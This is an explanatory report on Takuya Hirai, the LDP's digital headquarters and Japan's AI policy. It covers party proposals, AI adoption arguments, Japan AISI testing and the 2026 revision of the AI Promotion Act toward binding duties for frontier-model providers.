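# Takuya Hirai and the Liberal Democratic Party's AI policy

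## Who is Takuya Hirai, and what is his role in the LDP's AI policy?

Takuya Hirai (born 1958) is a member of Japan's House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament. He heads the digital headquarters of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, where LDP lawmakers develop proposals for government policy on data, online administration and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. In 2021 he became the first minister to run the Digital Agency, which leads the government's digital reform. Much of what outsiders credit to Hirai on AI comes from documents that others in his headquarters wrote, mainly groups under Masaaki Taira, another LDP lawmaker and former digital minister.

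### Career

According to the career list in *HIRAI Takuya*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Hirai graduated from Sophia University in 1980, joined the advertising company Dentsu, and in November 1987 became chief executive of Nishinippon Broadcasting, which he and his family own. He won a lower-house seat in Kagawa, on the island of Shikoku, as an independent in June 2000 and had joined the LDP by December. He chaired the party's IT strategy committee from 2009 and again from 2013, and took over its internet media division in 2010. He entered the cabinet in October 2018 as minister for IT policy, science, space and intellectual property. He returned to the cabinet in 2020 as minister for digital transformation under Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga. He became the Digital Agency's first minister when it opened on 1 September 2021, and held that post until Suga's government left office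 on 4 October.

It is less clear when he took over the digital headquarters. He was its head by May 2023, according to a party news item that nishio (2023) reposted in machine translation in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*. The evidence for 2025 is weaker. An undated profile from the events company TEAMZ, *Takuya Hirai*, lists him as head of both the digital headquarters and the party's public relations. It credits him with nine consecutive election victories, the ninth of which came in October 2024, so the profile dates from that month or later. He was still head in October 2026. He probably got the job some time after leaving the cabinet in 2021 and has probably held it continuously since, but both are inferences.

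His titles add to the confusion. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's *Japan's AI Future* (2026), the notice for a July 2026 press conference, described him as chair of the LDP's "Digital Nation" special committee, a post he took in October 2019, and credited that committee with the party's new digital strategy, Digital Nippon 2026. But the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026) records that the strategy came to the government from the party's digital headquarters.

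For years the headquarters was called the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society. The party added "AI" to the front of the name in autumn 2026. Hirai chaired the renamed body's first meeting on 13 October, with a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic as the guest. In *LDP's AI and Digital Society Headquarters Holds First Meeting* (2026), Kanehiro Akinai reported the meeting from the party's own announcement.

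### How a party proposal becomes policy

The headquarters' documents do not bind the government, but they have influence because the LDP is in power. The party's president is normally the prime minister, and most ministers come from the same group of lawmakers who sit on party committees.

Smaller groups under the headquarters do most of the work. A project team or subcommittee questions officials, academics and companies for some weeks, then writes a draft. The draft goes to the Policy Research Council, which vets party policy and is the parent body of the headquarters, as the title page of the LDP's *Digital Nippon 2023* (2023) shows. Once the council approves the draft, it becomes party policy. A delegation then takes it to the prime minister or the responsible minister, and officials decide how much of it to use in the government's plans and budgets.

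The AI white paper of 2023 is the best-documented case. The party set up its AI project team on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team held its first hearing that day, with officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency and a lawyer, Hiroyuki Sanbe. It held six more hearings by 23 March. The draft, the LDP's *AI White Paper* (2023), is dated 30 March and lists all seven hearings in an annex. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, spoke at the second hearing. Later guests included Sony's computer science laboratory, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, Microsoft Japan and Stability AI.

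Outsiders also helped with the writing. The team thanked a working group of four lawyers and one person from the consultancy McKinsey for a great deal of help in sorting the issues and drafting the text. One of the lawyers was Sanbe, the witness from the first day.

The team wanted a new national AI strategy and a single body to direct AI policy. It asked for more domestic computing power, quick pilot projects in ministries, such as drafting ministers' answers to parliament, and guidance on whether pupils may use chatbots. It also wanted the government to consider measures, including legislation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes. This last request was a departure, since Japan had relied on voluntary guidelines since 2019. The team warned that straying too far from Western rules could isolate the Japanese market.

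The party issued the final version in April. Taira announced on Twitter that the Policy Research Council had approved it, along with a companion paper on web3, the party's term for blockchain-based services. On 9 May the two teams handed both papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Two days later the government's new AI Strategy Council, chaired by Matsuo, met for the first time.

In the LDP's *Emergency Proposal on Ensuring AI Safety and Promoting Its Use* (December 2023), the headquarters credited the white paper, among other things, with speeding up government policy. It listed the AI Strategy Council and the Hiroshima AI Process among the results. Japan started the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on rules for advanced AI, as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies.

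The claim has some basis. At the end of March the project team was complaining that the government had no plans for an "AI Strategy 2023" and meant to cover AI in one chapter of a general innovation strategy. Six weeks later there was a council with a staff team. The government also met several smaller requests within the year, including a common policy on how ministries use generative AI and a guideline for schools.

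But a lot else happened in those weeks. Matsuo's *The Potential of Generative AI in Industry*, later prepared for a government meeting, includes a timeline of Japanese AI policy. It lists the party's project team second, right after ChatGPT, and omits the white paper. It places three events between the team's formation and the council's first meeting: the release of GPT-4 on 14 March, Google's Bard a week later, and a meeting on 10 April between Kishida and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Japan was also about to host the G7 summit in Hiroshima and needed something to propose there. The European Union and the United States were already working on rules, which the project team gave as a reason for Japan to hurry.

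The handover on 9 May is very unlikely to have led to the creation of a council that met on 11 May. The draft and the hearings may have had more influence, since officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency had attended from the first day. The party seems to have given the government a ready-made list of measures when ChatGPT and the G7 schedule had made some action unavoidable. How much the white paper contributed to the council's creation is unknown.

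Later proposals raise the same problem of timing. On 14 December 2023 the headquarters called for an AI safety institute, and the government announced one a week later, after Britain and the United States had founded theirs. On 19 December 2025 the party's AI and web3 subcommittee issued the LDP's *Emergency Proposal on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute* (2025), and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered an expansion of the institute the same day. The Cabinet Office's *Response to the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee* later printed the two texts one above the other. So the proposals reach the officials who write the plans. But when the request and the order come on the same day, the two sides have presumably talked beforehand, and the party's document may record an agreement they had already reached as much as it caused one.

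### Hirai and Taira

Hirai headed the headquarters above the AI project team and the web3 team, both of which Taira chaired. Their roles are easy to confuse because the cover of the March 2023 draft carries the name of Hirai's headquarters, though his own name appears nowhere in the draft. Both men have also been digital minister.

Their posts since 2023 look like this:

| Period | Hirai | Taira |
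|---|---|---|
| 2023 to autumn 2024 | Head of the digital headquarters | Chair of the AI project team |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Head of the digital headquarters and of party public relations | Digital minister, also in charge of cybersecurity |
| From October 2025 | Head of the digital headquarters | Deputy head of the digital headquarters, chair of the AI and web3 subcommittee, head of the party's cybersecurity headquarters |

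The Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki* lists all the portfolios Taira held during his year in government. On 20 May 2025, as minister, he received the yearly package of proposals from the headquarters, whose AI work he had until recently led. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) describes the package without naming Hirai. It is unclear who led the party's AI groups while Taira was a minister.

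Taira returned to a larger role than he had left. When Takaichi formed her government in October 2025, he took the three posts in the last row of the table, according to *Masaaki Taira Stays in Charge of AI and Web3 under the Takaichi Cabinet*, by the cryptocurrency exchange bitbank. The subcommittee he took over wrote the second big AI document, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). It is dated 19 May 2026, two days before the headquarters handed Digital Nippon 2026 to the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto.

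The LDP handles cybersecurity through a separate headquarters, led by Masaaki Taira, that reports directly to the Policy Research Council. It issued its own demands on 14 May 2026 in the LDP's *Proposal for Revising the National Security Strategy and Drawing Up the Japan Growth Strategy* (2026). This separation matters for AI because the most pressing worry about new models in 2026 was their ability to find software vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Taira explained to the business magazine Toyo Keizai why the party wanted a cyber response headquarters in the prime minister's office (Kuramae and Ito, 2026, *Asking Masaaki Taira, Head of the LDP's Cyber Headquarters*). The two bodies' responsibilities still overlap, since Hirai's headquarters chose AI-driven cyberattacks as the first subject under its new name.

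Hirai is one of several LDP voices on AI, and the highest-ranking one in the party's digital policy. He explained the party's digital strategy to the foreign press in July 2026, and his authority covers the whole digital programme, of which AI is a growing part. Taira has a stronger claim to be the party's main voice on AI. He chaired the group behind the 2023 white paper, leads the one behind its successor, and speaks for the party on AI and cyber risk. Matsuo's timeline also names Akihisa Shiozaki, another LDP lawmaker, as a member of the 2023 team. A sentence in a white paper is therefore weak evidence of what Hirai personally thinks.

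### Access for AI companies

AI companies have had regular access to the headquarters from the start. In 2023 a company or a trade association testified at five of the project team's seven hearings. At a sixth, one of the two academic witnesses, Kazuto Ataka of Keio University, also worked for the internet group Z Holdings. The Microsoft session was about ChatGPT and OpenAI.

Since then the guests have become more senior. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to Tokyo in October 2025 to open the company's first Asia-Pacific office. Anthropic reported that on the trip he addressed members of the LDP's digital headquarters and signed a cooperation agreement with the Japan AI Safety Institute. He also visited Takaichi on 29 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025). The Cabinet Office said she thanked the company for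 its cooperation and expressed hope for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. For the second white paper, the subcommittee heard Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The LDP's slide summary of *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) includes, near the top, his remark that today's changes are only the prologue to an enormous transformation of society.

Taira alone handles some of this contact. In May 2026 Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met him in Tokyo and promised to help Japan defend against cyberattacks. They discussed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had restricted who could use it. Jiji Press's *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026) relies on Taira's description of the meeting.

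Information that the companies provide can end up in government documents. In its response to the subcommittee's proposals of December 2025, the Cabinet Office gave a whole slide to Anthropic's reports on how attackers had misused its model Claude. Those reports are useful, and Anthropic is better placed than anyone to write them, but it also sells to governments and has a stake in how they regulate it.

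The party argues for working closely with the companies because Japan depends on them. In 2023 the project team judged that Japan could not easily build a competitive large model with its own resources in the short term, and recommended learning from foreign platforms while investing at home. Taira was blunter three years later, saying "We must involve Big Tech" in Jiji Press's *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), an interview about the same model.

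That is a good reason to invite the companies, but it does not explain who was missing from the 2023 hearings. The white paper opens with Matsuo's forecast that AI would probably affect nearly all white-collar work, and later discusses copyright and the future of Japan's content industry, yet no trade union or group representing artists or publishers testified at any of the seven hearings.

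## Why does Hirai want Japan to adopt AI quickly?

Hirai's headquarters gives four reasons to adopt AI quickly. Japan started late, its workforce is shrinking, the government's use of AI would encourage others to use it, and a country that only rents foreign AI is vulnerable to its owners' decisions. The party chose Hirai to present its strategy to the foreign press on 2 July 2026, but the best-known phrases around that event came from others. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan called Japan a "latecomer" in its notice, and the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that Japan could become an "AI colony".

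*AI White Paper 2.0* contains the fullest version of the argument. The party released it as part of the Digital Nippon 2026 package, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. Taira's subcommittee wrote the paper, and Hirai may weigh the four reasons differently.

### From digital government to an "AI-driven nation"

AI has gradually become the main subject of the headquarters' yearly packages. Digital Nippon 2023 was mainly about remaking government, and the 2024 edition was about data. The party's slogan for AI in those years was "the world's most AI-friendly society". In May 2026 the subcommittee set a bigger goal, an "AI-driven nation", because it thinks AI has changed from a tool that answers questions into one that carries out tasks. The industry calls such systems agents. A user sets a goal, and the software plans the steps,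 operates other programs and checks the results.

In an AI-driven nation, officials and companies would redesign their institutions on the assumption that AI is always running. The subcommittee calls this AI transformation, or AX, and contrasts it with handing out AI tools. For example, a ministry would rework its whole process for benefit claims, including its data, its staffing and who has the authority to decide, rather than just have officials draft replies with a chatbot. The subcommittee also expects AI agents to file applications and place orders for people, so it wants to revisit rules on identity, liability, tax and social security that assume a human is acting.

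The government took up the same language within two months. On 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi announced a programme called "Japan AX" and said it would begin with public administration, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The government's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated four days later, lists measures to accelerate deployment first, ahead of those on development and governance. The party also borrowed from the government, as its proposals on robots build on a strategy that the government had issued in March.

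In October the government started a council on AI and digital reform. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told ministers to produce, by the end of the year, a description of what AX should look like in 2030, principles for changing regulations, and an action plan to ease labour shortages quickly.

### How far behind is Japan?

When the government argued for the AI Promotion Act in 2025, it cited figures showing that 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. The figure for Japan is now out of date.

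According to the party's figures from May 2026, the share of Japanese firms with a policy of actively using generative AI is about half that in the United States, Europe and China, and firms mostly use it for writing, looking things up and research. Among firms with fewer than 100 employees, less than 10% use AI at all. The subcommittee blames a lack of skilled staff and money, and executives who do not see the need for AI. It also mentions executives who think AI is a magic wand and give impossible orders.

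These figures support the claim that Japan lags in AI use, with two caveats. A firm can have a policy of active use without its staff using AI much. The figure for small firms shows low use, but there is no foreign figure to compare it with, so it doesn't show that Japan is behind.

Although Japan has been late to adopt AI, it is a major supplier to the chip industry that AI depends on. It has 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, second to the United States. It also has 53% of the market for silicon wafers and 78% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits.

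A country that adopts AI late can buy better and cheaper systems and learn from others' mistakes, so being behind is not by itself a reason to hurry. The subcommittee's best argument for hurrying is in its chapter on self-driving cars. Newer systems learn to drive from large amounts of recorded driving, so each car using them supplies data that improves the next version. The British company Wayve expects to have its system in Japanese manufacturers' cars in fiscal 2027, while Japan's own developers are still working with older designs built from separate modules and hand-written rules. The subcommittee argues that if this continues, only the foreign systems will improve and Japanese carmakers will depend on them. This argument is good for any market where use produces the data that improves the product, but much weaker for a small firm deciding whether to buy a writing assistant this year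 or next.

### Fewer workers, and the wrong ones

The population figures are the firmest part of the case. Japan had about 74.2 million people of working age in 2022 and is projected to have 55.4 million in 2050, a fall of 25%, according to slides that Matsumoto presented in December 2025. That is an average loss of about 670,000 people a year. The subcommittee presents this as an advantage, arguing that Japan has more to gain from automation than any other country because it is so short of workers. In July 2026, Kihara also cited rapid population decline when he called for society to make the fullest use of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

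However, the worker shortages and the automation are in different occupations. The party's own examples of shortage include truck driving, construction and care for the elderly. The AI agents now on sale replace office work, and the subcommittee expects them to take over simple and repetitive white-collar tasks. It cites an OECD estimate that 27% of occupations are at risk of automation. That is close to the 25% fall in the workforce, but automation does not make up for the fall unless displaced workers change occupations. An accounts clerk who loses a job can fill a vacancy in a nursing home only if the clerk is willing to move and can do the work.

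The party accepts much of this objection. It says the transition will be painful and that inexperienced young workers seem to suffer most from AI agents, so training them is at least as urgent as retraining older workers. It wants regular research on AI and the labour market, better retraining, and AI job matching at Hello Work, the public job centres. It also wants ministries to advertise the appeal of jobs outside the office.

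The plan is to move office workers into jobs that are short of staff. Its success probably depends more on pay and conditions in those jobs than on advertising. The white paper promises stronger safety nets in its opening chapters, but its detailed proposals on employment cover research, training and changing jobs, and none would raise or extend unemployment benefits.

Digital Nippon 2026 is more optimistic about jobs. According to a summary by the finance newsletter Japan FinTech Observer, *The LDP's "Digital Japan 2026" Policy Proposal* (2026), the party rejects the idea of AI replacing workers and speaks of "advanced essential workers", such as nurses who leave paperwork and lifting to machines. That is plausible for nurses but offers little to clerks.

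### Government as the first user

Gennai is the government's main AI system for its own staff. The Digital Agency built it so that officials could use generative AI safely, and it combines a chat assistant with applications for administrative work. In its February 2026 slides on Gennai, the agency argued that government should adopt AI first because public services will need it to survive the shortage of staff, and because companies will be more willing to use and invest in AI once the state has shown that it can use it safely.

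In December 2025 Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials be able to use Gennai from the following May. By May 2026 the subcommittee expected it to reach about 180,000 officials, across all ministries and agencies, by the end of September. The subcommittee also wanted the Digital Agency to add AI agents within the year and let officials build small applications by describing them in ordinary language. Digital Nippon 2026 assigns Gennai the jobs officials most dislike, such as preparing ministers' answers to parliament and arranging travel, partly to keep young civil servants from quitting, according to Japan FinTech Observer.

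Both user numbers count officials who have access to Gennai. They do not measure how often officials use it, how many hours it saves them or how many mistakes it makes. A company deciding whether to follow the government's example would want to know these things.

The party and the government also disagree, at least in emphasis, on what has to happen before AI can help. Japanese offices have long had to simplify their procedures before digitising them, which is slow and expensive. Japan FinTech Observer describes Digital Nippon 2026 as an attempt to skip that step, since AI can now read messy Word and Excel files and ministries no longer need to tidy everything first. But in June 2026 the Digital Agency told ministries, in *Requests to Ministries on Making AX and DX More Effective*, that they must reform their procedures to benefit from shared systems, which it said included government AI.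 The subcommittee agrees with the agency and wants every ministry to redesign its personnel, accounting and general affairs work around AI.

Both could be right about different jobs. An AI that reads untidy files can already save someone from retyping them, but it does not remove an unnecessary approval. If the headquarters wants AX and not only faster paperwork, it also has to do the slower work of removing such steps.

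AI adoption will be harder for local governments than for the national government, which cannot simply switch them over. Local governments deliver many of the services that people use, but their record with earlier digital projects is poor. Japan FinTech Observer reports that in late 2025, 52.3% of them were failing to meet the original deadlines for moving to new systems. Those were ordinary administrative systems, not AI, but the same small offices would have to install the AI. The subcommittee admits that national and local governments share too little data and software, and that many offices still follow procedures from before computers.

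The party wants to share both software and people with local governments. The Digital Agency has an open-source version of Gennai that they can install, and the party wanted the first one to do so during fiscal 2026. It also wants a national body, "GovTech Japan", modelled on an organisation in Tokyo that lends technical staff to municipalities and buys systems jointly. The Cabinet Secretariat's July 2026 reform draft also called for prefectures to give small municipalities more help. These measures fit the problem, since town halls without engineers need technical staff more than another strategy. But one adopter by March 2027 is a modest target for a programme the party considers urgent.

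### Sovereign AI and AI sovereignty

The quickest way to put AI in every Japanese office is to buy it from American companies, but that deepens the dependence Matsumoto warned about.

The subcommittee tries to get around this by distinguishing between two terms. It uses "sovereign AI" to mean a country developing and owning its own general-purpose model, and "AI sovereignty" to mean being able to keep running AI, choose between suppliers and bargain with them, regardless of who built the model. The party prefers AI sovereignty, and calls complete self-sufficiency neither realistic nor strategic.

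The party uses Gennai as an example of AI sovereignty, because a ministry could run an American model in it today and switch to another if the supplier raised prices or cut off service. Sovereign AI alone would mean owning a Japanese model, even if it were worse and ran on foreign chips. The party takes a different approach to defence, where it says some command systems should connect to allies' software, but Japan should control where it stores sensitive data and who can open it.

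Being able to switch models is a sensible answer to dependence on one company, but a weaker answer to dependence on one country. If all the good alternatives in Gennai are American, a decision in Washington could affect all of them at once, and switching would not help. The party offers two further protections. One is Japan's strength in chipmaking equipment and materials, which it hopes will make the country too important to cut off. That would give Japan bargaining power, but threatening to withhold materials would hurt chipmakers and allies well before it restored a ministry's access to a model.

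The other protection is to build more AI in Japan. The party wants the economy ministry to develop a shared model for robots and other machines, through a project with a budget of ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026. As part of this project, the party wants a system for agents that matches the top models on a widely used index by 2027. This target is very ambitious, given the party's doubts in 2023 about building a competitive model at home.

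The party's more promising strategy is to focus on specialised AI for industries such as manufacturing and care, where Japanese firms have practical knowledge that foreign developers lack. The subcommittee concedes that general-purpose models may eventually replace the specialised ones, and concludes that Japan must move faster. That possibility could also be a reason to spend less on specialised models.

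### Finance run by agents

The party has the same worry about money. It expects people to let agents shop, pay and invest for them, and thinks some of those payments will run on blockchains, using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the yen or the dollar) or tokenised bank deposits. If foreign companies set the standards and the tokens are in dollars, the subcommittee argues, Japan will lose business and some control over its currency and payment systems. It wants the financial regulator to support trials, and ministries to settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions, since only people and organisations can be parties to a transaction under current law. This legal problem exists whatever technology carries the payment. The case for blockchains is weaker, because the party also wants to know whether existing payment systems could handle constant automated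 transactions, and they might. So far, in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Summary 2026* (2026), the government has agreed to consider clarifying how various laws treat stablecoins. Taira, not Hirai, is acting chair of the party's team on the subject, according to a company press release reposted by Washinmura (2026).

### Privacy

Specialised AI needs data, and the party treats privacy law partly as an obstacle. The subcommittee lists concerns about the personal information act among the reasons companies find it hard to use data for training robots. It asked the Cabinet Office to make the most of an amendment to that act, then before parliament, to help companies use data. It also wanted private AI developers to have quick access to government agencies' data. Digital Nippon 2026 proposes examining whether the law should require everyone to get a My Number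 card, the national identity card, though without penalties for refusing, according to Japan FinTech Observer.

The party says developers should build in protections from the design stage. The government has made more specific promises about the public data. In its July summary, the Cabinet Secretariat said it would consult interested parties and then write guidelines on which fields come first, how companies must keep the data safe and how to supervise them. It also plans a certification scheme for the companies that take part. How well this protects people will depend on the guidelines, including whether they let hospital patients and benefit claimants refuse to have their records used.

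## How does Hirai think the most capable AI models should be regulated?

Hirai has said little in public about regulating frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. He has warned that attackers are probably using AI already, and he has presented his party's slogan, "responsible agile governance", to the foreign press. He does not appear to have said whether developers should face binding rules, what Japan should do about foreign companies that ignore it, or whether anyone should test a model before its release. Groups under his headquarters have taken positions on rules and testing. In November 2026 the government proposed binding rules that go further than those positions.

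### What Hirai has said himself

Hirai made his clearest remarks on 13 October 2026, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to the renamed headquarters about cyberattacks that use AI. According to Akinai's summary of the party announcement, Hirai opened by saying that AI was very probably involved in recent attacks. He added that people's feel for AI and its dangers depends on whether they belong to a generation that uses it routinely.

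He did not say which generation worries more. Heavy users may better understand what the tools can do, or they may have stopped noticing the risk. The remark would fit a campaign to teach the public about AI, which the party also wants, but it implies no particular view on regulation.

Hirai's suspicion about the attacks was reasonable. Anthropic had reported that in September 2025 attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations around the world. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made decisions at only four to six points in each operation. A year later the company described another group, apparently Russian intelligence, that had automated its work from writing attack tools to removing stolen data. Neither case shows that AI was behind any particular attack in Japan.

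Other lawmakers at the meeting asked for closer ties between Anthropic, the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) and the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's cyber policy. Their request would place no duty on Anthropic or any other developer.

Hirai's other relevant appearance was his July press conference on Digital Nippon 2026, whose full title in the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's notice ends with "Responsible Agile Governance". He presumably agrees with the main idea of a strategy he chose to present, but not necessarily with every proposal in it.

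### From "more or less regulation" to "designing trust"

The party's documents have moved slowly towards binding rules since 2023. According to the LDP's summary of the AI project team's first white paper, the last of its five parts covered a new approach to regulation. The team was already open to legislation against the most serious harms.

In 2024 the team suggested more specifically that operators of AI that is highly important as social infrastructure might have to report on how they keep it safe. Members of its working group included this idea in a draft "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act". The party calls that draft the foundation of the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but the law left out the reporting duty. In 2026 the AI and web3 subcommittee's *AI White Paper 2.0* still asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether Japan needed one.

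The subcommittee also said the argument over "more or less regulation" was out of date. It instead proposed "designing trust" by combining rules with technical controls and better public understanding of AI. The technical controls include testing and auditing models and building in guardrails, which limit what a system will do.

The subcommittee's more contentious proposal is for parliament to keep reviewing and updating binding law on AI before harm occurs. Japanese legislators normally start work on a law once a serious accident or harm has shown the need for it, but the subcommittee thinks AI changes too fast for this. The party uses "agile" to describe statutes as well as voluntary guidelines, as MLex noted when the white paper came out.

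The subcommittee's firmest demand was that the Cabinet Office consider penalties for companies that, in bad faith, ignore requests made under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. Article 16 lets the government gather information about AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. The subcommittee argued that the United States, Europe and China have broad legal authority over AI companies, so in an emergency Japan could be the last to find out what was happening.

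### What a developer would have to do

Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release because it is so good at finding software flaws. A useful test of these ideas is how the party's version of responsible agile governance would apply to another developer that wanted to sell a similar model in Japan.

During development, the company would assess the model's risks, build in controls and make the system auditable. The party calls this "security by design" and wants developers to make it a habit. Before launch, the company could ask Japan AISI to test the model, as the subcommittee had proposed in December 2025.

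At launch, the company would probably publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The National Cybersecurity Office would analyse it and share its assessment within the government. If the danger looked serious, the office would work with Japan AISI to warn the public and the operators of critical infrastructure. The financial regulator would organise exercises in which banks practise responding to an AI-driven attack.

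If the Cabinet Office still had questions, it would send them to the developer under Article 16, and the developer could face a penalty for refusing in bad faith to answer. This is the only step in the party's proposals that would clearly compel the developer to do anything. Government agencies would carry out most of the other steps.

The proposals for strengthening Article 16 include no power to delay or stop a release. Under them, holding back Mythos would still have been Anthropic's decision. A less careful company could put such a model on sale, answer the government's questions truthfully and stay within the law. So the party's approach would help Japan learn about a dangerous model and prepare for it, but do much less to keep it off the market.

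### Testing by the Japan AI Safety Institute

Testing before release could fill part of that gap, and the party has made two urgent proposals about the institute that would do it.

In the proposal of 14 December 2023, the headquarters argued that other countries had moved past rulemaking and begun practical work on safety. It cited Britain's AI summit, the new British and American safety institutes, an American executive order, and guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries. With so many foreign examples, the government may well have been planning the institute it announced a week later. The institute, Japan AISI, opened in February 2024, with its secretariat at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body.

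In its second proposal, of 19 December 2025, the subcommittee called for a much bigger role for the institute. It wanted developers around the world to entrust the institute with evaluating their frontier models before announcing or supplying them. It also wanted the institute to get better at testing models' ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The institute would at first rely on other public agencies and private organisations for technical help, and later do the work itself.

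That would take many more people. The party asked for 60 staff as a first step, up from 30, with secondees from every ministry and salaries above the civil service scale. In an order issued the same day, Prime Minister Takaichi aimed for 200, to match Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's response. Five months later the subcommittee was still calling for more staff, more flexible pay and secure funding.

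In July 2026 Takaichi promised to strengthen the institute and to review the AI law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The institute has meanwhile tested how well some models can develop attack code, Akinai's news site reported. On a 16-point scale, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 2.80 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute called the ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, "limited". These tests are useful, but the open-weight models were already publicly available when the institute tested them.

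Japan AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Its agreement with Anthropic covers evaluation methods and keeping up with new developments, which is a smaller commitment than handing over an unreleased model. Anthropic also works with the American and British institutes, so it may see a third round of tests as duplicated effort. Japan AISI would have to offer something the others lack, such as tests in Japanese or knowledge of Japanese infrastructure, or the law would have to require its involvement.

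### The AI Promotion Act and its revision

The current law requires very little. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), only one of the law's 28 articles, Article 7, really addresses companies, and the law contains no penalties. Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. The firm also notes that the second AI Basic Plan, of July 2026, commits the government to "active and continual review" of the system, including the law itself. The subcommittee had asked for something very similar in May.

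There is also public pressure to do more. The Cabinet Office lists many citizens' anxiety about AI's risks among the reasons for the 2025 law, alongside slow adoption. Taira told Toyo Keizai in November that voters in his district were frightened by the run of cyberattacks and some asked whether their money in the bank was safe, Kuramae and Ito reported.

The government began its review on 28 October 2026 in a working group of seven people: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, who belonged to the party's AI team in 2023 and is now a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting. He told the group that arguing over whether to strengthen or relax regulation was no longer enough. The white paper uses nearly the same wording.

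Members of the group found gaps in Article 16, according to Akinai's *Government Working Group Drafts Safety Duties for High-Performance AI* (2026). Article 16 is written for cases where someone has already violated people's rights, so the government may have no basis to demand a report when harm is only likely. Existing industry laws do not fill the gap because they mostly cover the use of AI, not the development and testing of models.

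On 11 November officials presented a draft that sorted AI by capability and type of risk. They saw a strong need for new binding law only where a highly capable model poses one of a few specified risks, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. Providers of such models would have to take safety measures and report to the government. The government could recommend changes and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

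A fuller outline followed a week later, which the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun detailed in *Outline for AI Law Review Limits Penalties to Those Who Defy Reports or Orders* (2026). The outline covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could seriously disrupt society. The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that companies would be penalised for defying the government after it intervened, not for neglecting safety. On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill, and the government hopes to finalise it early and then submit it to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

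The table compares the current law with the party's proposals and the working group's outline.

| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Party proposals (December 2025 and May 2026) | Working group outline (18 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Developers should adopt security by design | A legal duty for providers of highly capable models |
| Reports to the government | Voluntary | Consider penalties for bad-faith refusal; keep examining safety reports | Compulsory after serious harm or on request, with penalties |
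| Government orders | None | None under the Article 16 proposal | Yes, with penalties |
| Testing before release | No requirement | By Japan AISI, when a developer entrusts it with a model | A larger role for Japan AISI, still undefined |

The government has taken up the party's idea about penalties and added a safety duty, with orders to enforce it. Hirai does not appear to have responded publicly to the drafts. He may agree with them, or he may prefer to negotiate in private.

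The outline does not yet define a highly capable model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the threshold in California and some other American states is ten times higher. A computing threshold is easy to check, but one member of the Japanese group noted that the amount of computing needed to train dangerous models will fall over time, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of them. Measuring what a model can do would be a better guide to its danger, but it would require a competent tester. Japan AISI is the obvious candidate, so its staffing is more urgent than it might seem from a debate about thresholds.

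### Can Japan bind foreign developers?

Critics of voluntary rules say that foreign companies can ignore them. The working group has some evidence for this. It wrote in its outline that certain companies did not cooperate with investigations under Article 16, but it did not name them, so they may not all be foreign.

Informal pressure sometimes works. After a foreign company's video generator produced material resembling famous Japanese works, the subcommittee wrote that requests from the government or the LDP had led foreign operators to make some improvements in such cases. A company that wants good relations with Japan will often respond to a polite request. In an emergency, though, the government would most need information from the company with the most to hide, which is also the company least likely to respond to such a request.

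The opposite objection is that hard rules would drive foreign developers away or make them launch late in Japan. Of the six companies the working group heard from on 11 November, Google came closest to making this objection. It warned against a rigid approach, opposed duties that apply before a company offers its AI, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Anthropic, by contrast, called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that a single evaluation and a single report count in every country.

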